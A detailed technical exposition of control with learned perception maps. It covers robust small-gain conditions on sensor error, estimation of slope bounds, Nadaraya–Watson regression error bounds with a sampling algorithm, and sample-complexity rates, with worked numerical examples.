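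These bounds are exact in this loop. If the error is e(x) = −0.05 − 0.5x, which satisfies all the assumptions, and every disturbance equals 0.1, the state follows x⁺ = 0.16 + 0.6x. Starting from zero, it moves to 0.16, 0.256 and 0.314 and approaches 0.4, where the error is −0.25.

With S = 0.8, the condition allows a peak gain of at most 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06, and the controller doesn't meet it. The product S‖Φ_e‖ is 0.96, so the series still has a finite sum, but the resulting bound on the state is 4, which is outside the radius of 1. If the error is e(x) = −0.05 − 0.8x within that radius, the state follows x⁺ = 0.16 + 0.96x and leaves the radius at the eighth step, after which the slope bound no longer limits the error.

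No other linear controller would satisfy the condition. The equations for system responses include Φ_w(j+1) = aΦ_w(j) + Φ_e(j), with a = 1.2 and Φ_w(1) = 1. Since Φ_w has to die out, repeated use of this equation gives

Φ_e(1)/a + Φ_e(2)/a² + Φ_e(3)/a³ + … = −1

The weights 1/a, 1/a² and so on are all at most 1/a, so the absolute values of the Φ_e(j) must add up to at least a. The peak gain is therefore at least 1.2 for every linear controller, including those with memory. D is at least 0.1, because a disturbance always shifts the next state by its full size.

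The designer therefore has to improve the sensor. The condition would hold if better data or a smoother map lowered S to 0.7, or if the slope bound of 0.8 were valid out to a radius of 4. Reducing R₀ to zero would not be enough, because the allowed gain would rise only to 1.125.

### Choosing the controller by optimization

In waypoint tracking, D depends on the controller, so the designer cannot fix it in advance. Let Δ be the largest distance between successive waypoints, and let ρ be the largest distance from a waypoint to the training data. Let Φ_t be the response of the tracking error to changes of waypoint. The vehicle's distance from the data is at most its distance from the waypoint plus the waypoint's distance from the data, so

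D ≤ Δ‖Φ_t‖ + ρ

The condition in the theorem then holds if

(S + R₀/r)‖Φ_e‖ + (Δ/r)‖Φ_t‖ + ρ/r ≤ 1

The terms on the left-hand side all count against r. If r is 2 metres and some waypoints lie half a metre from the data, that distance takes up a quarter of r before the designer has chosen a controller. Longer jumps between waypoints take up more of it. A more accurate map, with smaller R₀ and S and a larger r, allows waypoints farther from the data or longer jumps between them.

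This constraint keeps the cost finite but does not make it small. Dean and colleagues therefore treat the error level ε as a second unknown and solve

minimize ‖ [ ΔQ^½Φ_w H, εQ^½Φ_e ; ΔR^½Φ_uw H, εR^½Φ_ue ] ‖ over Φ and ε

where a semicolon separates the rows of the matrix and H describes how a change of waypoint enters the state. The objective is the worst weighted state or input for waypoint changes up to Δ and sensor errors up to ε. The solution has to satisfy the linear equations for system responses, the budget constraint, and

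S(Δ‖Φ_t‖ + ρ) + R₀ ≤ ε(1 − S‖Φ_e‖)

The last constraint, which includes the missing S, ensures that the error really does stay within the level ε used in the objective.

The program is convex in Φ for any fixed ε, but not in Φ and ε together, because ε multiplies Φ_e. The designer can therefore solve it for a series of ε values and keep the result with the lowest objective value. Dean notes that the search needs to cover only a limited range. No controller meets the constraints below some value of ε, and the objective value rises with ε once ε is large.

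The program has to balance tracking against sensitivity to sensor error, and the stable system x⁺ = 0.9x + u + w shows how the right balance depends on S. Suppose that the controller is u = −k(x + e), disturbances are at most 0.05, R₀ = 0.05, r = 1, and the target and training state are both at zero. The theorem gives these bounds on the state:

| Gain k | S = 0.5 | S = 0.9 | S = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
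| 0 (ignores the sensor) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.50 | No guarantee |

If S is below 0.9, stronger feedback gives a tighter bound. Above 0.9, ignoring the sensor gives the tightest bound, which is possible only because this system returns to its target on its own.

Another way to keep a vehicle near its data is to plan a new short path at every step and require each one to stay inside the safe set. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that this works well in practice, but it is difficult to prove in advance that an acceptable path will always exist. *VIGOR-MPC* (2026) describes several recent planners that allow for perception error by tightening their constraints, for example by planning for a narrower lane than the real one. Some enclose the perception noise in a set and keep a tube of possible paths within the limits.

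### Estimating the slope bound

The guarantee depends on S, which describes both the learned map and the unknown camera. Dean and colleagues propose estimating S from a second set of data. Around each training state x_d, the designer collects N images at known states x within the radius r and computes the slope ‖e(x) − e(x_d)‖/‖x − x_d‖ for each image. The largest slope is the estimate Ŝ.

The true S may be larger, because the steepest point may lie between samples. To limit the difference, Dean and colleagues assume that the error has a Lipschitz constant L within the radius, and that the steepest slope occurs at least a distance τ from the training state. If every state within the radius is at most ν from a sample, then

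S ≤ Ŝ(1 + ν/τ) + Lν/τ

This follows from comparing the steepest point with the sample nearest to it. The error changes by at most Lν between these two points. Between the training state and the sample, it changes by at most Ŝ times their distance, which is at most ν more than the distance from the training state to the steepest point. Adding the two changes and dividing by the distance to the steepest point, which is at least τ, gives the result.

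With Ŝ = 0.4, L = 1, τ = 0.5 and ν = 0.05, the designer can use S = 0.54. For r = 1, a grid this fine needs (r/ν)² = 400 samples around each training state if the state has two coordinates, and 160,000 if it has four. A training path of 200 states in two dimensions would require 80,000 extra images.

The images also need accurate position labels. If each label can be wrong by 2 centimetres, the difference between two measured errors can be wrong by 4 centimetres. For two positions 1 centimetre apart, this alone could change the measured slope by 4.

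In the dissertation, Dean no longer estimates S but assumes it is known. The estimate is valid only under further assumptions, such as Lipschitz continuity, which Dean considers no more natural than assuming that S is known. To obtain a bound on S, the designer would have to know L, which limits a stronger property than S does.

Sampling cannot supply that upper bound on L. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) points out that a Lipschitz constant is a supremum over all points, and data leave some points out. Data can provide a lower confidence bound that approaches the true value as more are collected. The largest observed slope does not provide an upper bound either. A map that fails at a single position, as in Dean and Recht's example of instability, would almost certainly pass a test on randomly chosen positions.

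Statistical methods can estimate how far the true maximum lies above the observed one. To estimate a Lipschitz constant of a system's dynamics, *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022) takes the largest slope in each of many batches of random pairs of points, fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima, and uses the upper end of the fitted distribution as the estimate. This method assumes that the batch maxima follow the distribution that extreme value theory predicts for large batches, and a very rare spike in the error may not appear in any batch. Dean and colleagues note that the bootstrap, the standard method of resampling the same data, typically does not give a consistent estimate of a maximum.

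Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VISION-SLS*, control nonlinear systems without the slope bound. They measure the map's error on a calibration set and fit a polynomial b(x) that lies above the measured errors at most points. The fit keeps b(x) low on average and penalizes errors that exceed it, but does not forbid them. The resulting error bound varies with the state, and an optimizer can evaluate it with little computation. In their view, Lipschitz-type bounds can be rigorous but typically lead to constraints that are too conservative or not smooth. Their bound is most reliable near the calibration data, and a designer who moves the robot to a new environment has to fit it again.

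### Whether the caution is necessary

The theorem shows that a small enough peak gain is sufficient, but a controller that violates the condition might still work. Dean and colleagues call robust control "notoriously conservative" and look for cases in which no weaker condition would be enough.

The scalar loop x⁺ = ax − k(x + e) is such a case. Suppose that the map is exact at the target, there are no disturbances, and the error is proportional to the state, so that e = Jx. Then

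x⁺ = (a − k − kJ)x

and the loop is stable only if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1. For every J between −S and S to be safe, |a − k| + |k|S must be less than 1. Since the peak gain is |k|/(1 − |a − k|), this is the same as S‖Φ_e‖ < 1. The condition is therefore exact for this loop, whatever the gain k. The loop with a = 1.2, k = 0.4 and e = −0.5x, in which the vehicle never returns to its target, lies exactly at this limit.

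Dean and colleagues prove a more general version for the task of returning to the origin. They consider the controller that minimizes some cost subject to ‖Φ_e‖ ≤ α. They assume that, without this constraint, the best controller's peak gain equals its steady-state gain, which is the largest lasting shift that constant errors of size one can cause. Then there is an error function, with a slope bound S equal to one over that peak gain, for which the constrained controller brings the vehicle back to the origin if and only if α < 1/S.

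The proof constructs the error function from the premise that some constant error shifts the state by the peak gain times the error's size. The function is proportional to the state and scaled so that the shifted state produces that same constant error, which keeps the state there.

The example is a double integrator, a model of a vehicle that moves along a line, as the drone does along each of its axes. The vehicle's sensor reports its position and velocity.

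The controller is the LQG controller with equal weights. The sensor underestimates both position and velocity by the true position divided by the peak gain. With a time step of 0.5 and disturbances and sensor noise of variance 1, the peak gain is about 3.15. When the vehicle stands still at position 1, the sensor reports a position of 0.68 and a velocity of −0.32. A vehicle actually in that state would already be returning at a suitable speed, so the controller applies no force and the vehicle stays at position 1.

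Dean and colleagues report that this example satisfies their premise, but that depends on the time step. With the step of 0.1 used in their experiments, the peak gain is about 3.3, while constant errors cause a shift of at most 2.3. The peak gain is larger because of brief swings in velocity that cancel out over time, so the proposition does not apply.

The premise is restrictive because the peak gain adds absolute values, while the steady-state gain keeps the signs. The two are equal only if the response to each error never changes sign in the state coordinate with the largest gain. Systems whose responses never become negative are called externally positive. According to *A Convex Characterization of Robust Stability* (2015), their H∞ gain always occurs at zero frequency, so a constant signal is the worst case. *Robust stability and stabilization of uncertain linear positive systems* (2012)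 adds that the stability of a loop of such systems depends only on their steady-state gains. Many good controllers overshoot slightly and then correct, so their responses change sign.

If the sensor reports only position, as a single camera image does, no linear controller for the double integrator can satisfy the premise. Imagine the vehicle coasting away at constant speed while the sensor error grows at the same rate in the opposite direction. The sensor always reads zero and the controller does nothing. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be the effects of a position error on the position one, two, three and more steps later. For the response to reproduce this motion, they must satisfy

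φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃ + … = −1

φ₁ + 2φ₂ + 3φ₃ + … = 0

Some of the φⱼ must be positive, because otherwise the second sum would be at most −1. The peak gain in position therefore exceeds the steady-state gain, which is exactly 1. The steady-state gain in velocity is zero. The proposition thus does not apply to the drone or to the vehicles in Dean and colleagues' experiments.

Outside the class of exact cases, the condition can be stricter than necessary. For example, if an error moves the state by 1, 1 and −1 over the next three steps, the peak gain is 3, so the condition requires S to be below 1/3. But an error proportional to the state makes this loop unstable only if its slope has a magnitude of at least 1/2. In some systems, part of this excess caution is easy to remove. If the image depends only on position, the derivation works with distances and peak gains in position alone, so swings in velocity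 no longer make the condition harder to meet.

Yet some loops outside the class are very fragile. In Doyle's example, an LQG controller loses stability when a sensor overestimates every distance by 6%, an error with a slope of only 0.06. A perception map's error at a given position can also change over time, as the light changes or traffic moves, which strengthens the case for caution. *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* proves that a modified small-gain condition is necessary and sufficient for the stability of a nonlinear system under time-varying nonlinear perturbations. The proof concerns signals of finite energy, so it does not carry over directly to peak values.

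### The 2020 experiments

Dean and colleagues tested their controllers in two simulated settings. The simpler one used 64 by 64 pixel images of a blurry white circle moving on a black background. The other used the driving simulator CARLA, which produced 800 by 600 pixel images from a car's dashboard camera. Both vehicles moved as double integrators along two independent axes with a time step of 0.1, and had to follow a fixed path repeatedly.

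The training images were collected while a controller with access to the exact state drove each vehicle along the path, with random deviations of up to 0.1. The images therefore covered a narrow band around the path.

For the circle, the perception map was a linear function of the pixels. For the car, they compared two maps:

- A convolutional neural network, with a single convolutional layer followed by a linear fit to the car's position and heading. It needed about 30,000 training points.
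- A visual odometry method built on ORB-SLAM, a program that maps visual landmarks while locating the camera among them. The researchers built the landmark map from a single run of 200 images. During operation, the method matched each new image to a stored one and worked out the camera's position from the landmarks that the two had in common.

Full SLAM systems continually update their maps and smooth their estimates over time. Dean and colleagues left out both features so that the error would depend only on the training data. They then plotted each map's error against the distance to the nearest training point and found a pattern consistent with the slope bound.

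LQG and L1 controllers were designed for each map, both in the ordinary way and with the constraint on ‖Φ_e‖. For the robust LQG controller, the optimizer minimized the usual average cost while limiting the peak gain from sensor error. In 200 simulated runs, both types of robust controller kept the vehicle within a limited distance of the training data. The ordinary controllers drove it away from the data, which caused the perception map, and then control, to fail.

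The ordinary L1 controller failed even though its design allowed for the worst sequence of errors within a fixed bound. The design did not account for the fact that the vehicle's own movements could make the errors larger.

The evidence has other limits. Dean and colleagues reported the median tracking error with upper and lower quartiles, whereas the theorem concerns the worst case. The car followed a very simple model and stayed near one path that the training data covered well. The visual odometry method may also violate the slope bound, because its error can jump when it matches the wrong landmarks. The robust controller still behaved safely with this method, which Dean and colleagues take as a sign that no such mismatch occurred during those runs.

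More recent experiments use vehicles with nonlinear dynamics. Leeman and colleagues trained maps on features from DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, with about 300,000 data points for a simulated car and 2 million for a simulated quadrotor. They compared their robust controller with one designed for perfect observations, in 750 runs per task. The car violated a constraint in 1.6% of runs with the robust controller and 6.5% with the other. The quadrotor violated no constraints with either controller. Their theorem rules out violations as long as the assumed error bounds are valid, so the car's violations with the robust controller suggest that a fitted bound was too low in those runs.

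## Dense sampling and a uniform error bound for the learned sensor

Unlike a robust controller, a certainty-equivalent controller is not designed to tolerate sensor errors, so a guarantee for it has to come from the accuracy of the perception map. Dean and Recht give a small example in which average accuracy is not enough. They prove that a map learned from evenly spread training data can be accurate everywhere in a region.

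### How an error at a single point can destabilize the loop

Take the unstable system x⁺ = 1.2x + u with the controller u = xʳᵉᶠ − 1.2x̂, where x̂ is the map's estimate of x. If the map is perfect, the state at each step equals the previous waypoint. Suppose instead that the map is exact between −1 and 1, except at 0.5, where it returns 0. It also returns 0 whenever |x| ≥ 1. The vehicle starts at 0, and the waypoints are 0.5, then 0.4, then 0 from then on.

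| Step | Position | Estimate | Waypoint | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.44 |

From then on the position grows by 20% at every step, although every waypoint was well inside the trained interval. With a correct estimate at step 1, the vehicle would have moved to 0.4 instead of 1. The growth in position requires both the fault at 0.5 and the map's failure beyond 1. Without the fault at 0.5, the vehicle would never have left the interval, and if the map worked beyond 1, the controller would bring the vehicle back to its target at the next step.

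Dean and Recht construct similar waypoints for other linear tracking controllers. In the dissertation, Dean uses disturbances instead of waypoints and notes that arbitrarily small ones can be enough. With the gentler controller u = −0.3x̂ and the fault at 5/6, the loop can fail without any disturbance. A vehicle that starts at 25/27, or about 0.93, moves to 5/6, where the map returns 0. It then moves to 1, and its position diverges.

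The average error of this map over the interval is zero, so no bound on the average error, however small, can support a worst-case guarantee. If the disturbances are random and vary continuously, the vehicle has zero probability of landing exactly on 0.5 at any step, so the example does not show that such failures are likely.

However, faults in real maps have some width. If the map fails on a stretch 0.001 wide around 0.5, its average error over the interval is still only 0.00025. But a vehicle whose positions are spread evenly over the interval would enter that stretch about once in 2,000 steps, or every three to four minutes at ten steps per second.

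Tests on held-out data have the same limitation. Leeman and colleagues check their error bounds by measuring the share of held-out samples whose error lies below the bound. In one task, a constant bound of 0.05 held for 99.8% of the samples along the trajectory, but this percentage does not show where the other 0.2% occurred or how far they exceeded the bound.

A worst-case guarantee therefore needs a uniform error bound, which holds at every point of a region. To obtain one, the designer has to rule out large errors in small areas between the training points.

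### Nadaraya–Watson regression

Dean and Recht use a simple learning method, whose predictions are weighted averages of nearby training labels. Nadaraya (1964), in *On Estimating Regression*, and Watson (1964), in *Smooth Regression Analysis*, proposed it independently. For a new image z, the estimate is

ĥ(z) = (1/s_T(z)) Σₜ κ(d(zₜ, z)/γ) yₜᵗʳᵃⁱⁿ, with s_T(z) = Σₜ κ(d(zₜ, z)/γ)

where d measures the distance between two images, and both sums run over the T training images zₜ. The kernel κ turns distance into a weight between 0 and 1, and it is zero for images more than one bandwidth γ away. The sum of the weights, s_T(z), is the coverage at z. Where the coverage is zero, the map returns 0, just as the map in the example does outside its interval.

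Suppose for simplicity that the distance between two images equals the distance in metres between their camera positions. Let γ be 0.5, and let the weight fall linearly from 1 at distance zero to 0 at distance γ. The new image comes from position 0.30.

| Training position | Label | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.4 |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.4 |
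| 1.40 | 1.43 | 1.10 | 0 |

The coverage is 1.6, and the estimate is (0.4 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.62)/1.6, or about 0.248. With perfect labels it would have been 0.25. The total error is about 5.3 centimetres, of which 5 come from averaging over places other than 0.30 and only 0.25 from noise in the labels.

For the drone, d is the Euclidean distance between two images, each a list of 360,000 pixel values, and the bandwidth is 25,000. Two images are within one bandwidth if their pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 255, differ by less than about 42 in root mean square. Dean and Recht also tried distances based on a pretrained neural network, on blurred images and on edge detection, and found no benefit.

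### Bias and noise

The same split works in general. Since each label is Cxₜ + ηₜ, the sensor error is

e = Σₜ aₜ(Cxₜ − Cx) + Σₜ aₜηₜ

where aₜ is the weight of training point t divided by the coverage, so the aₜ add up to 1. The first sum is the bias, which remains even if the labels are perfect. To bound it, Dean and Recht assume that both g and its inverse h are Lipschitz continuous:

d(g(y), g(y′)) ≤ L_g‖y − y′‖∞ and ‖h(z) − h(z′)‖∞ ≤ L_h d(z, z′)

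The constant L_g limits how fast the image changes as the vehicle moves, and L_h limits how far apart two positions with similar images can be. Every training image with a positive weight lies within γ of z, so its position is within γL_h of the true position. The bias is an average of these position differences, so it is at most γL_h.

The bias is usually smaller in the middle of the data, where training points on opposite sides pull the estimate in opposite directions, than at the edge, where they all pull it the same way. If training positions densely fill the interval from −1 to 1, the kernel in the table gives an estimate of 0.9 for a vehicle at 1.2, so the controller corrects too little just as the vehicle is leaving the data. The coverage is zero from 1.5 outwards.

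This argument requires a kernel that is zero beyond a fixed distance, which rules out the Gaussian kernel because it gives every training image some weight, however distant. *An Upper Bound of the Bias of Nadaraya-Watson Kernel Regression* (2020) derives a bound on the bias for the Gaussian kernel under local Lipschitz assumptions. The bound is valid for any bandwidth, whereas the classical analysis is inaccurate for large ones.

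The second sum, the noise term, shrinks as coverage grows. For a fixed image z with coverage s of at least 1, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖e‖∞ ≤ γL_h + 2σ_η √( log(p²√(1 + s)/δ) / s )

Dean and Recht give this pointwise bound without the factor 2 and without the 1 under the inner square root. They treat noise between −σ_η and σ_η as if its effective size were σ_η/2, but noise that takes the values −σ_η and σ_η with equal probability has a standard deviation of σ_η. *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2023) derives a bound for the same estimator that includes the factor 2.

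In the drone simulation, σ_η is formally 20 metres because the program clips the Gaussian label noise at that value. The noise has a standard deviation of only 20 centimetres, and the pointwise bound still holds if this standard deviation replaces σ_η. With δ = 0.01 and p = 2, the noise term is then at most 22 centimetres at a coverage of 25, 12 centimetres at 100 and 6 centimetres at 400.

The designer must balance the two terms when choosing the bandwidth. Suppose γL_h is 10 centimetres and the coverage is 100, so the total is 22 centimetres. Halving the bandwidth halves the bias bound, but in two dimensions it also cuts the coverage to about a quarter, and the total rises to 27 centimetres. Doubling the original bandwidth also raises the total, to 26 centimetres.

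A designer can compute everything in the pointwise bound except L_h from the training data. L_h is as hard to measure as the Lipschitz constants in the robust approach. The map and the controller work without a known value of L_h, but the designer needs one to quantify the guarantee.

### Noise in data from a running controller

The noise term is a weighted average, which is harder to analyze when the training data come from a moving vehicle. The controller reacts to the training sensor's noisy readings, so the noise at one step influences where the vehicle goes and which images it collects later. The weights in the average therefore depend on the earlier noise.

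The proof uses the fact that the noise at each step is still fresh, with mean zero whatever has happened up to the moment of the image. Let S be the sum of the noise values multiplied by their kernel weights, and V the sum of the squared weights. For any fixed number b, the quantity

exp(bS/σ_η − b²V/2)

has an expected value of at most 1, because each new term multiplies the expected value by at most 1. The b that would give the tightest bound depends on the data, so the designer cannot fix it beforehand. Averaging over all b with a standard normal distribution avoids the choice, and gives

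exp( S² / (2σ_η²(1 + V)) ) / √(1 + V)

This average also has an expected value of at most 1. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Solving for S gives

|S| ≤ σ_η √( 2(1 + V) log(√(1 + V)/δ) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. Dividing by the coverage, and using the fact that V is never larger than the coverage, gives the noise term. For a position with p coordinates, the argument applies to each coordinate separately.

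In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) use the same kind of bound for a rover that has to learn which terrain is safe while driving over it. The map has a finite number of cells, so they can apply the bound to each cell and add up the probabilities of failure. They point out that if the bandwidth stays fixed, the bias does not vanish with more data, so the rover can never reduce its uncertainty below the level of the bias. In tests on Martian terrain data, their algorithm found nearly three times as many safe cells as an established method and never entered an unsafe one.

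Adding up the failure probabilities at each position doesn't give a useful bound on the sensor's error, because a drone can be at infinitely many positions. The sensor also needs enough training samples near every position.

### Sampling the region evenly

Dean and Recht obtain this coverage with a sampling algorithm. It produces one training pair per round and repeats the following steps T times:

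1. Reset the vehicle to a random starting state, whose entries are at most σ₀ in size. The algorithm does not observe this state.
2. Draw a target position uniformly from the cube ‖y‖∞ ≤ r̄.
3. Compute a sequence of n inputs that would take the vehicle from the origin to the target, where n is the number of state variables. Such a sequence exists because the system is controllable.
4. Apply these inputs for n steps, and add a stabilizing feedback based on the training sensor.
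5. Record the final image and the training sensor's final reading.

The feedback is necessary because the starting state is unknown, and in an unstable system the effect of a wrong guess would otherwise grow at every step.

The vehicle does not reach the target exactly. The unknown start still has some effect, and the feedback carries the training sensor's noise into the vehicle's motion. Suppose that the effect of either on the position after k steps is at most Mβᵏ times its size, with M ≥ 1 and β < 1. Then the final position differs from the target by at most

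b = M max(σ₀, σ_η)/(1 − β)

The scalar system x⁺ = 1.2x + u illustrates this blur. With the feedback −1.2yᵗʳᵃⁱⁿ and one step per round, the starting state cancels, and the vehicle ends at the target minus 1.2η. If the sensor noise is at most 5 centimetres, the vehicle misses the target by at most 6 centimetres. The miss does not make the label less accurate, because the training sensor measures the vehicle's actual position.

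The blur does thin out the samples near the edge of the cube. With targets between −1 and 1, the final positions are evenly spread between −0.94 and 0.94, and beyond that they become rarer. The averages also need training points on all sides. The sampled region must therefore exceed the region in which the vehicle will operate. If r is now the half-width of the operating region, the condition is

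r̄ ≥ r + b + γ/L_g

Dean extends the algorithm to vehicles that are also subject to disturbances during sampling. The printed bound on the blur uses the largest of the three noise sizes, which can be too small because disturbances and sensor noise act at the same time, so their sizes have to be added.

For the drone, n is 4, so if a step lasts a tenth of a second, the drone has to reach targets tens of metres away in 0.4 seconds. The theory allows this because it doesn't limit the inputs, but a real drone would need many more steps per round.

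### The coverage lemma

Under the condition on r̄, the expected coverage at any position in the operating region is at least

μ = T V_κ (γ/(r̄L_g))ᵖ

The bracketed expression, raised to the power p, is the share of the sampled cube that certainly lies within one bandwidth, and V_κ is the kernel's average weight there. This step also requires that the kernel's weight never increase with distance. Dean and Recht do not list this requirement, but ordinary kernels meet it.

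Because the rounds are independent, the actual coverage is unlikely to fall far below its expected value. Dean and Recht use Bennett's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent variables, to show that

s_T(z) ≥ ½√μ

with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

T ≥ (8/V_κ) log(1/δ) (r̄L_hL_g²/γ)ᵖ

The lemma's proof gives the stronger result s_T(z) ≥ ½μ. For example, suppose r̄ = 1, γ = 0.1, p = 2 and L_g = L_h = 1, with the kernel from the table, for which V_κ = 1/3. With 30,000 samples, the expected coverage is at least 100. The lemma as stated guarantees a coverage of 5, while its proof guarantees 50.

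The lemma holds for one position at a time. With δ = 0.01, each position has a 99% chance of sufficient coverage, but the chance that all positions have it at once could be lower.

### From finitely many points to all of them

The proof of the uniform bound places a fine grid of H points over the operating region to cover every position at once. It applies the coverage lemma and the pointwise bound at each grid point, with δ divided by a multiple of H, so that the bounds hold at all grid points simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. The bounds loosen slowly as H grows, since H enters only through its logarithm. In the drone example with a coverage of 400, a grid of a million points raises the noise term from 6 to about 10 centimetres.

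Between grid points, the proof relies on the smoothness of the kernel. Let L_κ be the Lipschitz constant of κ. If zᵢ is the image at the nearest grid point, the noise term at z differs from the noise term at zᵢ by at most

2σ_η T L_κ d(z, zᵢ) / (γ s_T(zᵢ))

The distance d(z, zᵢ) is at most L_g times the grid spacing, so a fine enough grid makes this difference negligible. Where coverage is good, this method cannot produce a map with an error at one isolated point, like the one in the example, because a smooth kernel produces a smooth map. This step would fail for a kernel that jumps from 1 to 0 at the edge of the bandwidth. Murali and colleagues can allow such a kernel because their rover visits only finitely many cells.

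The result is the uniform convergence theorem. Let the algorithm sample with r̄ = √2·r. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every image from a position with ‖Cx‖∞ ≤ r satisfies

‖e‖∞ ≤ γL_h + c σ_η T^(−1/4) (√2·L_g r/γ)^(p/4) (√(p log(T²/δ)) + 1)

The theorem has three conditions. The bandwidth must leave room for the blur within the extra margin of the sampled region:

γ ≤ L_g((√2 − 1)r − b)

The number of samples must be large enough to give sufficient coverage at every grid point:

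T ≥ (8p/V_κ)(√2·L_hL_g² r/γ)ᵖ log(T²/δ)

It must also be large enough that the number of grid points fits inside the logarithm in the bound:

T ≥ V_κ^(−1/3) (24L_κL_h)^(4/3) L_g^(p/3) (r/γ)^((p+4)/3)

Dean and Recht state the theorem with c = 1. Their proof gives c = √2/V_κ^¼, and correcting the noise size doubles this, so c is about 3.7 for p = 2 and the kernel in the table. With enough data, the bound with c = 1 still holds, because the true coverage is much higher than the theorem assumes.

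Nadaraya (1970), in *Remarks on non-parametric estimates of density functions and regression curves*, had already given conditions under which this estimator's largest error over an interval tends to zero as the amount of data grows. Dean and Recht add an error bound for a finite number of samples and a way for a vehicle to collect those samples using its own controls. The number of samples required grows exponentially with p.

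The theorem applies only while the vehicle stays in the operating region. Keeping it there is the controller's task.

### What happened outside the sampled region

In their drone simulation, Dean and Recht flew the drone in circles with radii of about 35 to 45 metres for 2,000 steps instead of using the sampling algorithm, so the data covered only a ring. They then measured the errors of several maps on a grid of 2,500 positions. The Nadaraya–Watson map and kernel ridge regression, a related method, both had small errors within the ring and larger ones elsewhere.

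Visual odometry, which matches landmarks between images, had very small errors at many positions and large ones at scattered positions where the matching failed. This pattern resembles that of the single-point example, and an average would largely hide it. The researchers summarized the errors by their median and 99th percentile, neither of which bounds the worst-case error.

With the Nadaraya–Watson map, the drone then followed an oval path that stayed inside the ring. A second, narrower path passed within 32 metres of the centre, where training images were sparse. On this path, the errors grew until the drone left the covered region, and the loop became unstable. The map briefly worked again when the drone crossed the ring, but the drone did not recover.

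The car failed even though its target path lay within the well-sampled positions, because a dashboard image also depends on the car's heading, and the training runs had covered only a narrow range of headings at each position. The resulting errors made the car drift off the path until it left the region that the training data covered, and the loop became unstable. Samples have to be spread evenly over every variable that affects the image, and each variable increases p. The full version of ORB-SLAM, which adds new images to its map during the drive, completed the same task.

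### The assumptions behind the bound

The theorem requires an exact inverse h with a finite Lipschitz constant L_h. *ATOM-CBF* (2025), which concerns control with images unlike the training data, describes an exact inverse as a common assumption in this field. The size of L_h also matters, because the bias bound is γL_h, where γ is the bandwidth. Two images of 360,000 pixel values can be at most 153,000 apart, and the drone's training positions were up to about 80 metres apart, so L_h is at least 80/153,000. With the bandwidth of 25,000 used in the simulation, the bias bound is at least 13 metres.

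The theorem therefore doesn't explain the small errors inside the ring. The real bias is smaller because only images within one bandwidth of each other contribute to it, and those images may come from positions much closer together than a single constant for the whole region would imply.

The resets make the rounds independent, as the coverage lemma requires. Dean and Recht note that a designer can approximate a reset by letting the stabilized vehicle run long enough without new inputs. A single continuous flight, like the one in their simulation, does not meet the independence condition. The pointwise bound still applies, and the designer can compute the actual coverage from the images.

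The training sensor supplies the labels and stabilizes the vehicle during sampling. Its noise must have mean zero. If a satellite receiver's readings are all 50 centimetres too far east, the learned map will have the same shift, and more data will not remove it.

The theorem also assumes that g is the same during training and use. If every pixel became 42 units brighter, each image would move by slightly more than the drone's bandwidth, and even a training image from the same position would have no weight in the average. The coverage may then fall to zero, which a designer can detect during the flight. But the new image may instead resemble training images from somewhere else, and the designer cannot detect this from the coverage.

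One remedy is to treat such changes as part of the model. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes the closed loop with a separate variable for the environment and relies on experts to identify the factors that matter most. In the sampling approach, the training data would have to cover each of these factors as another dimension.

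## How many samples the uniform bound needs

The best bandwidth γ balances the bias and noise terms of the uniform error bound, and this balance determines how many training samples T a designer needs for a given accuracy. Dean and Recht's proof supports a faster rate than the one they published.

### The published rate

Let K stand for everything in the noise term except T and γ, including the logarithms. The bound then has the form

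‖e‖∞ ≤ γL_h + K T^(−1/4) γ^(−p/4)

Setting the two terms equal gives

γ = (K/L_h)^(4/(p+4)) T^(−1/(p+4))

and the error is twice the bias, 2γL_h. It therefore falls as T^(−1/(p+4)), up to logarithms. For the drone, with p = 2, this is the sixth root of the number of samples.

### A faster rate from the same proof

The exponent comes from one loose step in the coverage lemma. Recall that the expected coverage at a position is at least μ = T V_κ (γ/(r̄L_g))ᵖ. Bennett's inequality shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

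s_T(z) ≥ μ − √(2T V_κ log(1/δ)) (γL_h/r̄)^(p/2)

The lemma already requires Tγᵖ to exceed a certain multiple of log(1/δ), so the subtracted term is at most μ/2. The coverage is therefore at least μ/2, which is linear in T, but Dean and Recht use the smaller lower bound ½√μ.

They do not pursue the stronger bound, but the rest of their argument works with it unchanged. At each of H grid points, the noise term is at most 2σ_η√(ℓ/s_T), where ℓ = log(2p²H√(1+T)/δ). Between grid points a distance ν apart, the kernel's smoothness adds at most 2σ_ηT L_κL_gν/(γs_T). Choosing ν = γ√(μ/2)/(T L_κL_g) keeps this addition below 2σ_η/√(μ/2). Together with s_T ≥ μ/2, this gives

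‖e‖∞ ≤ γL_h + 2σ_η √(2/(T V_κ)) (r̄L_g/γ)^(p/2) (√ℓ + 1)

The number of grid points is about (r/ν)ᵖ, so ℓ grows only as fast as log T. Balancing the two terms now makes γ proportional to (log T/T)^(1/(p+2)), and the error falls at the same rate. The coverage condition must hold at all grid points, so Tγᵖ must exceed a multiple of log T. With this bandwidth, Tγᵖ grows at least as fast as T^(2/(p+2)), so the condition holds for large enough T.

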